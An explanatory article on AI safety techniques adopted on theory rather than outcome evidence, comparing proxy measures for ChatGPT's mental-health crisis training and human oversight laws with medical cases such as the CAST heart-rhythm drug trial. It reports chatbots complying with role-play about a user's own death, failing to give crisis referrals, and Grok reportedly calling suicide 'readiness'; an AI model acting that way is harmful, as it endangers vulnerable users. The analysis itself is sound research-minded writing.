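# AI safety techniques adopted on theory rather than outcome evidence

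## What theory, proxy measures and outcomes can each show

AI safety techniques are methods for making AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as having a person check a system's decisions or testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Developers, legislators and researchers have adopted many of them because of theoretical arguments, based on a mechanism or a proof, that they should reduce harm. Outcome evidence, meaning data on whether the harm becomes rarer or milder when a technique is in use, has often come later or not at all.

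Besides the theoretical argument and the outcome, there is usually a proxy, which is easier to measure than the outcome and stands in for it. A doctor who wants to prevent strokes can track a patient's blood pressure, and a company that wants to prevent misuse can count how often its model refuses dangerous requests. Medical researchers call these proxies surrogate endpoints. They have decades of experience with misleading ones, and much of the vocabulary for judging safety techniques comes from medicine.

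### One safeguard, from argument to outcome

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had changed how its chatbot ChatGPT answers users in mental distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to train the model to recognise distress, de-escalate the conversation and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI estimates that in any given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at over 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

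The argument for the training depends on at least four steps: the model detects the distress, it suggests suitable help, the user seeks that help, and the help lowers the danger. Each step is plausible, but if each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it (an invented figure), all four would hold only about 41% of the time. The user's step can fail even with a professional involved, because advice to see one does little for someone who cannot tell the professional that they are suicidal. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, at the age of 29, after months of confiding in ChatGPT. She already had a human therapist, who did not know that she was suicidal.

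OpenAI checked the training with proxy measures. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares an August version of GPT-5 with an October one. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on a test of mental health conversations, and from 0.874 to 0.933 on a test for self-harm intent. *ChatGPT*, an article by the German news site heise, reports another test, of about 1,000 difficult conversations, in which the new version answered as OpenAI specified 91% of the time, against 77% for the earlier GPT-5. If the error rate is the distance from a perfect score, errors fell by about 90% on the mental health test, 47% on self-harm intent and 61% on the difficult conversations. The apparent size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on which conversations the testers chose, and OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The tests also measured answers against OpenAI's own specification,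 so a high score shows that the training changed the model's behaviour as the company wanted, but not that the specification was right.

Outside testers have used other proxies, with mixed results. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI oversight, simulated more than 50,000 conversations across 77 model variants. It found that current chatbots almost never explicitly encourage suicide, but often still comply when a user asks for fiction or role-play about the user's own death (Digital Trends, *AI chatbots are safer than before*). *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots detected distress well but frequently failed to refer users to resources. A company that publishes only its detection score or only its referral score therefore gives a misleading picture.

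The harshest test concerned ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026. Researchers at Common Sense Media, a media and technology watchdog, posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Parents' accounts received only a handful of alerts after conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Clinical reviewers judged much of the crisis content sound but found that many conversations lacked a referral they should have included. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the missing alerts show little about the finished product. Inactive controls would be a weaker explanation for the missing referrals, which do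 not obviously depend on a parent's account.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) takes from medicine the condition that a proxy supports claims about a hard endpoint, such as death, only if it predicts that endpoint in the target population. A proxy that doesn't meet this condition can mislead. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) describes how American regulators cleared the Wingspan stent in 2005 on provisional data that it could widen narrowed arteries in the brain. Wider arteries were expected to mean fewer strokes. But in the only randomised trial, which reported in 2011, 14.7% of patients given the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, against 5.8% of those given medical treatment alone.

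None of the ChatGPT figures above measures suicides, suicide attempts or visits to a doctor. Outcome evidence would require counting such events among users of the retrained model and among a comparison group whose model lacked the training, because suicide rates also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Random assignment gives the cleanest comparison, and it can show an effect even if nobody can explain the mechanism. But according to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a successful trial supports a bounded claim about one intervention, one outcome and one setting, so a trial in which AI-written summaries save doctors time does not establish that the summaries preserve clinical meaning. Similarly, a trial of ChatGPT's crisis training in adults would not establish whether the training has the same effect for teenagers or in the next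 model.

### No data, weak data, null results and harm

People often use the phrase "there is no evidence" for four different situations without distinguishing them. The physician R. S. Braithwaite objected to this in an essay reprinted in BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013). He noted that nobody has run a trial of looking both ways before crossing a street, so it is technically correct to say there is no evidence that it saves pedestrians. The same phrase can describe a practice that researchers have tested thoroughly and found useless.

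There is no outcome data on looking both ways before crossing a road, and OpenAI's published scores include none for ChatGPT's crisis training. Without outcome data, we can judge a technique only by the theoretical argument for it and any proxy measures.

Weak data cannot settle whether a technique works, because they come from studies that were small, lacked a comparison group or took place in artificial conditions. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving the same safeguard. Four models were given 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which a patient with post-traumatic stress deliberately revisits the traumatic memory. The models tended to calm the patient and insert crisis resources. This would score well on a crisis test, but it interrupts the treatment. At the highest severity, three of the four models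 scored between 0.22 and 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, although all four scored about 0.91 or more for acknowledging the patient's distress. The scenarios were simulated, and a panel of language models did the scoring. The study gives therapists good reason to look for harm, but it does not estimate how many patients are harmed.

A null result is a study that finds no detectable effect. How strongly it suggests that there is no effect depends on the study's power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect existed. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although its planners had calculated that it needed 1,800. It had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. The investigators still concluded that the treatments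 were equally effective, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion. Similar reasoning made doctors slow to appreciate clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Most of the single trials had looked negative, with only five of 24 showing a statistically significant benefit, yet the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in mortality.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) includes a large trial of compression stockings for stroke patients. National guidelines recommended the stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots occurred in 126 of 1,265 patients with stockings (10%) and in 133 of 1,262 without (10.5%). A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about three percentage points fewer clots to about two points more, so the trial is consistent with a small benefit but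 rules out a large one. A result like that should lower confidence in a technique far more than the bleeding trial could. Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives, makes this intuition exact.

The stockings trial produced a null result on the intended benefit but also evidence of harm, with adverse events in 5% of the patients who wore stockings and 1% of those who did not. The four labels therefore apply to a technique paired with a particular outcome, and it is a mistake to give the technique as a whole a single label.

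### Reversal and the tomato effect

The stockings are an example of reversal, in which a better study finds that an established practice is harmful or no better than doing less. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* distinguishes this from replacement, in which an effective practice gives way to a better one. It gives the heart-rhythm drugs that doctors once prescribed after heart attacks as an example of reversal. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials in three leading journals, or 13%. Of those trials, 1,373 tested new practices, so the share among trials of established practices is about 24%. Investigators and editors do not select practices at random, so neither percentage is a failure rate for medicine as a whole.

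Theory can also lead people to reject something that works. *The Tomato Effect* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 1984) names this error after the North Americans who long refused to eat tomatoes. Although Italians ate tomatoes, North Americans believed the fruit was poisonous because the plant belongs to the nightshade family, which includes deadly species. In medicine, the effect occurs when doctors ignore or reject an effective treatment because it does not make sense under accepted theories of the disease. The paper's three historical examples, all treatments for joint disease, are colchicum, gold and high-dose aspirin. While doctors neglected colchicum, they treated gout mainly with purgatives, which fitted the theory of the day but did not work.

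Goodwin and Goodwin suspected that a dementia drug of their time, ergoloid mesylates, might be another case. Its makers had introduced it to widen blood vessels in the brain. When studies found no change in blood flow, academic doctors lost interest, although more than 20 placebo-controlled trials had reported better memory and behaviour. If Goodwin and Goodwin were right, doctors let a failed proxy outweigh favourable outcomes, the reverse of the stent case, in which regulators accepted a successful proxy when nobody had measured outcomes.

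Only outcome measurements can reveal that a safety technique in use is useless or that a doubted one works. Without them, a useless technique can stay in use indefinitely because its defenders never see a contrary result, and a good one can continue to look unproven.

### Why AI safety has few outcome data

The gravest harms that AI safety work aims to prevent, such as mass-casualty weapons built with a model's help or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, have not happened, so there is no observed rate for a safeguard to reduce. Zero events in 1,000 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, and a group without the safeguard would probably show zero as well. Other harms do occur, but researchers cannot ethically study them directly. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of severe emotional dependence on a chatbot and recommends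 proxy scenarios instead. It warns that proxies cut off from real use tend to end up measuring what is easy to count, such as refusals that contain certain keywords.

Models can also be replaced before a trial has time to measure lasting outcomes. Seven weeks separate the two versions of GPT-5 in OpenAI's comparison. A meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials of mental health chatbots, which Suhas and colleagues cite, found that symptoms improved most at around eight weeks and that no substantial effect remained at a three-month follow-up. A trial long enough to detect that fading would have continued after the first GPT-5 version was replaced. Studies without human participants fall behind too. A preprint of April 2026, the subject of IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, and by that autumn researchers were using Opus 5.5. The meta-analysis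 does show that controlled trials with chatbot users are feasible, at least for common conditions such as depression. But such trials have become relatively rarer. Half of studies of older rule-based chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with 16% of studies of chatbots built on language models.

Companies could compare a deployed system with and without a safeguard, since they control which users get which version, but they seldom publish such comparisons. OpenAI published a partial one for "safety summaries", a ChatGPT feature for recognising risk that becomes clear only over time. It reported that answers in everyday chats remained broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference. This is useful evidence about whether the feature makes chats worse for ordinary users, but it doesn't show whether the feature reduces harm. Outsiders can rarely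 provide the missing evidence. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a position paper on child sexual abuse material, lists third-party assessment of existing safeguards as an open problem and notes that companies may lack the incentive to give access. Tests before release cannot fully substitute for such access, because some failures appear only in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that rely on outdated information.

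*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) surveyed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by main focus, based on their titles and abstracts. A second pass kept the 2,182 papers in which safety was at least as important as any other goal and recorded the kinds of evidence in each. Of these, 93.8% included automated metrics and 0.8%, or about 17 papers, included evidence from deployed systems. Among 4,226 papers on AI ethics, the shares were 68.5% and 4.8%.

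Silva checked several of the survey's labels against a second language model but reported no such check for evidence types, the labels that matter here. The label used to identify safety research was the least reliable of those checked, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.46, though a person who reviewed the disagreements sided with the original label in 29 of 34 cases. A paper that mentions a deployed system only in its body would not count. The corpus also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and industry reports, even though companies are the most likely to hold deployment data. Silva's definition of safety is narrow, and only 27.3% of the 1,882 papers that an earlier study had classed as safety research met it. The survey is mainly about the neglect of anti-Black harm, and evidence types are a secondary measurement.

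These flaws could change the 0.8% a good deal in relative terms, but they would have to be enormous to make deployment evidence common in conference papers on safety. The 93.8% of papers that used automated metrics may include some that also used other kinds of evidence, because a paper could carry several evidence labels. Using a metric is also not a fault in a paper about, say, the internal workings of a small model, which may make no claim about harm.

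### Adoption in products, in law and in research

Adopting a technique can mean three things, and each requires different evidence. OpenAI adopted crisis training in a product. It can revise the training in the next version, and it has the usage data that would show whether it needs to.

California has since adopted part of the same idea in law. Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026 and takes effect in July 2027, sets requirements for crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance. These are all actions a regulator can check, not outcomes. If referrals turned out to do little for teenagers, companies would still have to make them until the legislature changed the law. The Los Angeles Times reports that Common Sense Media sponsored the law and OpenAI endorsed it, so the two organisations agree on the requirements even though they dispute the test results.

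Adoption in research means that funders and scientists commit money and careers to a technique. Silva counted 761 safety papers on interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), 398 on alignment training and 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities. These counts indicate how much attention each area gets, but not how much money. A lack of outcome evidence is by itself a weak objection to researching a technique, since research is how anyone would get that evidence. The objection is stronger if, after years of work, a method that needs fewer resources has matched the favoured technique on that technique's own proxy measures.

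The main AI safety techniques differ in how widely they are used. Human oversight of automated decisions is a legal requirement in many places, and training on human preferences is standard in commercial chatbots. Debate between AI models is mostly a research programme, so if its results are weak, researchers will have wasted effort, but few people will be relying on a protection that may not work.

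## Heart-rhythm drugs after a heart attack

In the spring of 1989 about 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Many doctors believed the drugs would protect heart attack survivors from sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), run by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, found that survivors who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. The drugs had suppressed irregular heartbeats, the proxy for risk of sudden death, in every patient assigned to take them.

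### The argument for suppressing extra beats

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and its electrical system. Afterwards, the left ventricle, which pumps blood to the body, sometimes contracts before it has filled. Patients often don't notice these extra beats, but they can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic electrical state that soon kills unless the patient gets an electric shock. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that survivors with extra beats had about four times the mortality of those without. The argument for heart-rhythm drugs was that they suppress extra beats, which predict sudden death, and so should save lives.

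There was good evidence that extra beats predict death and that the drugs suppress them. Doctors inferred that the drugs would save lives, but earlier trials of heart-rhythm drugs had failed to support this. The record of CAST's pilot study in CDEK, a database of drug trials, lists possible reasons for those failures: the wrong drugs, too few patients, unsuitable patients, or no effect of arrhythmia treatment on mortality. Only the last would have counted against the theory. The other three were reasonable suspicions, since small trials often miss real effects, but they also let doctors keep believing the theory after it had failed its tests.

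The pilot randomly assigned 502 patients to four drugs or placebo between 1983 and 1985. It showed that encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed extra beats, and it found no sign of major toxicity. But each group had only about 100 patients. At the death rates CAST later observed over ten months, roughly three patients would die in the placebo group and eight in each of the encainide and flecainide groups. A difference that small could easily appear by chance, or be missed by chance when it was real.

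American regulators approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986 for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors wrote 586,000 prescriptions for the two drugs in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*. After the trial, a senior Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official said that only a small portion of this use was for life-threatening arrhythmias, the one purpose the agency still considered valid.

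### A trial of patients whose extra beats had already stopped

CAST began enrolling in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400 patients who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Before randomisation, each patient tried one or more of the three drugs while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeat. Patients could continue only if a drug suppressed at least 80% of their arrhythmia. The main trial excluded those whose arrhythmia got worse or who could not tolerate the drugs. By the end of March 1989, the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and randomised the 1,727 (75%) whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Each received either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo.

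This design let the trial test directly whether suppressing extra beats improved survival. If treated patients did no better, the reason could not be that the drugs had failed to control their extra beats. The design also favoured the drugs, because it removed the patients who had reacted badly at the start.

Among patients in CAST and its successor trial, those whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths than those whose beats were hard to suppress. These good responders differed from the others in ways that affected their survival, and adjusting for the known differences removed only a little of the gap. A doctor who saw only treated patients might therefore wrongly credit the drug when good responders lived longer. CAST avoided this mistake because everyone in its placebo group was also a good responder, so comparing the treated and placebo groups isolated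 the effect of continuing to take the drug.

The investigators were confident enough of a benefit to plan a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. According to DeMets and Friedman, the trial's independent monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm. In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled only Drug X and Drug Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients, and the other had 19 among 571. The board took no action because these were only about 5% of the deaths it expected by the end of the trial. Its caution was partly justified, because late reports from the clinics would have changed the count to 10 against 22, which no longer crossed the boundary. But the gap kept widening, and in April 1989 the board, which by then knew which group was taking the drugs, recommended stopping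 encainide and flecainide.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

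That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The final analysis in 1991 counted 63 deaths or resuscitated cardiac arrests among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) describes all of these as deaths, but the table that DeMets and Friedman reproduce shows that eight of the patients were resuscitated, seven of them on the drugs. Even without the resuscitated patients, mortality was more than twice as high on the drugs, with 56 deaths (7.4%) compared with 25 (3.4%) on placebo.

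Moricizine looked slightly better than placebo when the board stopped the other two drugs, so the investigators continued testing it in a redesigned trial, CAST-II. As *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains, they sought patients at higher risk and added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment. In the original trial, every patient had taken an active drug during that period, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused any of the early deaths. In CAST-II's first two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo. The board ended CAST-II in July 1991, when the main study had less than a 10% chance of showing a long-term benefit.

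### Which step failed

The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but did not save lives. One explanation is that extra beats are mainly a sign of a damaged heart. They would then predict death without causing it, and suppressing them would not repair the damage. This could explain why the drugs had no benefit, but not the excess deaths. The drugs must also have done harm in some other way, and that harm must have outweighed any benefit from suppressing the beats.

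Doctors already knew that the drugs could provoke new arrhythmias and weaken the heart's contractions, and either effect might have caused the extra deaths and cardiac arrests. Arrhythmia accounted for most of the excess, but other cardiac causes accounted for 17 deaths or arrests on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The investigators could not identify the mechanism even in their final analysis, but they could still conclude that these patients should not take the drugs.

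Ordinary safety monitoring would probably have missed the problem. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the interim results, reports that the drug companies' data on more than 3,000 patients showed no sign of such a serious effect. Heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly without any drug, so a doctor who loses such a patient has little reason to suspect the treatment.

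The proxy could also undervalue a good treatment. The cardiologist Maloney (1989) noted in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, had improved survival in similar patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. Someone who ranked treatments by how many extra beats they removed could therefore have preferred a drug that raised mortality to one that lowered it.

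### Bad reasoning or commercial pressure

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what the case shows. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, treats it as a warning that an argument from mechanism must cover all the relevant mechanisms and how each responds to the treatment. The argument for suppressing irregular heartbeats covered only one mechanism. Howick still thinks such reasoning should count as evidence where its problems can be overcome.

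Bennett Holman blames the drug industry instead. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises his account and accepts it for the sake of argument. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The FDA and the drug companies then held a conference to decide whether approval should require evidence on deaths or only on extra beats. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led it, had industry support and, according to Holman, blocked critical discussion of the theory. The FDA accepted extra beats as the measure, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee a benefit to patients. Companies then promoted the drugs through repeat publications, seminars and small trials designed to familiarise doctors with them.

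These accounts are compatible. Commercial pressure can explain why a disputed argument came to look settled, but not why it was wrong. An impartial conference would have lacked the same evidence, though it might have been more willing to admit that. The one-tailed design also suggests that the researchers running the publicly funded trial sincerely held the belief, even if marketing had helped to spread it.

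### What happened after the trial

Sales of the class of drugs that includes encainide and flecainide fell by 75% after the results came out, a faster decline than for many treatments contradicted by evidence. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide* reports this figure and also reports no sign of an effect from the drugs in national statistics. Coronary death rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no deviation as the drugs came into use and then went out of use.

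The steady fall in the coronary death rate gives little reassurance that the drugs were safe. If all 200,000 users had faced the excess risk seen in CAST, roughly 9,000 more would have died every ten months. That estimate is too high, because many users were not heart attack survivors. Even so, it would have added only four or five deaths per 100,000 Americans a year to a coronary death rate of 126 per 100,000 in 1985, an increase that is easy to miss when the rate is falling. The decline is a reason to doubt that the drugs killed hundreds of thousands of people, but it is compatible with several thousand deaths, so national death records could not reveal the harm that CAST found in a trial of about 1,500 patients.

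The CAST investigators said they did not know whether the results applied to other patients, and flecainide is still used for some of them. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the findings to people with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, without direct data. Avoiding the drug in those patients may be prudent, but CAST did not test it.

### How common reversals are

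Prasad and Cifu (2011), in *Medical Reversal*, name the heart-rhythm drugs as a famous example of reversal, alongside routine stenting for stable coronary disease. Famous examples don't show how common reversals are, so researchers have searched leading journals for others, and the rates they report depend heavily on the denominator they use.

The largest count of reversals comes from a 2019 review by Herrera-Perez and colleagues. It found 396, which is 13% of all the trials it covered and 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. The 24% figure is the better measure, because a new practice can fail a trial without reversing anything that doctors have adopted. Of the 1,644 trials, 1,229 had positive or inconclusive results and 415 looked like reversals. The reviewers dropped 19 of these because systematic reviews of the wider evidence contradicted them.

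Earlier counts used the *New England Journal of Medicine* alone. One, reported in Retraction Watch's *So how often does medical consensus turn out to be wrong?* (2011), covered a single year and found 16 reversals among 124 articles about a medical practice, or 13%. *A decade of reversal* (2013) covered ten years and found 146 reversals. These were 11% of the 1,344 articles about a practice, 40% of the 363 that tested an established practice, and 51% of the 284 that remain after excluding 79 inconclusive tests. The other 138 tests reaffirmed the practice.

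A broader definition of an established practice probably explains part of the difference between the 40% in the ten-year count and the 24% in the 2019 review, so the lower figure need not mean that medicine improved. Reversals made up similar shares of all the studies considered, 11% in the earlier count and 13% in the later one. But only 27% of studies in the earlier count were classed as tests of an established practice, compared with 54% in the later one, and a broader definition enlarges this denominator. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that their definition was broad and could include a practice in only occasional use. The reviews also covered different journals and years.

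Some of the reversals are also uncertain. A trial could count as negative if it failed to show that a practice was statistically superior to doing less, so a trial with low statistical power could make a useful practice look ineffective. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 109. The other 78 had no review. The confirmed reversals are about 13% of the trials of established practices.

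### Why these are not failure rates

All these percentages come from published trials, and selection can inflate them. Science-Based Medicine, a blog by doctors and scientists, points out that researchers may be good at picking doubtful practices to test and that leading journals may prefer to publish reversals. Nobody runs a trial of a practice whose benefit seems obvious, such as wearing a parachute when jumping from an aircraft.

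An invented example shows how much selective testing can inflate the reversal rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 established practices do not work. Because researchers already doubt some of the practices that fail, they test 50 of them, but they test only 75 of the 900 that work. Of the 125 trials, 50 (40%) produce a reversal, although only 10% of all the practices fail. If journals then reject some of the trials with reassuring results, the reversal rate among published trials is even higher.

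Selection can also hide failures, because many practices never face a good trial. *The reversal of cardiology practices* notes that only 11% of recommendations in American cardiology guidelines rested on the highest grade of evidence, while 48% rested on the lowest. Money also affects which trials take place. Industry alone funded 9% of the reversal studies that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, although it funded 35% to 49% of trials in a large American registry. That comparison is loose, since companies probably concentrate on new products, but a company has little reason to pay for a trial that might show its established product to be useless. The untested practices could therefore be better or worse than the tested ones.

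Applying any of these percentages to AI safety would also be a mistake. Reviewers could count reversals only because medicine had thousands of randomised trials with outcomes such as death or stroke. AI safety has no comparable collection of trials to calculate a rate from. Its techniques also differ from drugs in how people develop them and how quickly they change, so even an accurate failure rate for medicine would be a poor guide to whether human oversight or preference training works.

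## Human oversight of automated decisions

In New Jersey, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see the output of an algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment, but are free to ignore it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) calls this human oversight, meaning that a person exercises judgement when a system produces a particular prediction or decision. Legislators in many countries rely on such oversight to protect people from faulty algorithms. As with the heart-rhythm drugs, the theoretical argument is simple and plausible, and people discover its weak steps only when they measure the results.

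### The argument and what it assumes

The argument for human oversight is that automated systems make mistakes, and that a competent person who can reject their outputs will recognise the mistakes and stop them from doing harm. This assumes that the overseer can notice when an output is wrong, knows better than the system what the right answer is, and has the time and authority to act.

People who oversee automated decisions can lack the knowledge, time or authority to correct them. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Knowing better than the machine is hard because organisations usually automate a task when they expect the machine to outperform their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. The operator of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian,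 in 2018 had too little time to react. According to an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, the car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, which may prevent careless overrides but also weakens the checker's authority.

An overseer with all four abilities can still add errors by overriding correct outputs. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the overseer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs but wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct ones. Oversight then reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. A good system is right far more often than it is wrong, so even a small *w* can outweigh a large *c*. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 decisions with a 5% error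 rate, and an overseer corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly overrides 4% of its correct outputs. The overseer removes 30 of the 50 errors and adds 38 new ones, so the total rises to 58.

### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on it. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone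 acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, border and asylum authorities.

*Beyond Automation* explains that a companion rule, Article 26, requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover most of the abilities that the theoretical argument assumes, but neither can guarantee that the overseer's judgement will be better than the system's output.

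These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, says that late technical standards and slow national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also softened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

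When the duty does apply, regulators will struggle to tell whether anyone meets it. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a capability, but an inspector can observe only procedure, such as whether a company appointed and trained an overseer. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the text of the article supports him, since it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The presence of a trained overseer is therefore a proxy measure, as suppressed heartbeats were.

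### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned the controversial use of risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. He compared what the documents required with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people often cannot provide the oversight required of them.

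Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known, the EU's data protection law (GDPR), is already in force. An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves whatever the system recommends. Many disputed systems, including those in criminal courts, already leave the final decision to a person, so the restriction doesn't apply to them. Twelve of these laws also allow people to request human review after an automated decision, but people who have already been harmed must know about this right and have the means to use it.

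Another 14 documents emphasise that officials must keep their discretion. Judges in several American jurisdictions often use this discretion to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A judge may be right to detain someone against the algorithm's advice, because the judge may have information that the algorithm lacks, but it is harder to explain the racial gap that way.

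The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, though none defines the term. They suggest that overseers should be able to override the system, should understand how it works and should not depend on it. But greater understanding may not improve oversight. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which seeing a model's inner workings made people worse at detecting its errors.

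Green also finds that oversight requirements legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, but allowed judges to consult the tool in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that is never allowed to change a sentence is useless. He argues that if the court did not trust the tool, it should have examined the tool's quality instead of relying on judges to correct it.

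The evidence for the two findings differs in strength. Green's claim about human abilities rests on dozens of experiments and field studies, though he selected them himself and did not pool their results. He also reports a contrary case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. For the claim about legitimacy, he gives examples of officials defending a system by pointing to the person in charge of it. These examples show that the defence is common, but not how many agencies would have rejected the system without that defence.

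### The meta-analysis of humans and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, drawn from 74 papers out of 5,126 screened. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means that the combination did worse than its baseline.

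| Combination of human and AI compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of human or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone, in tasks where AI was better than humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Humans alone, in tasks where humans were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what oversight laws require.

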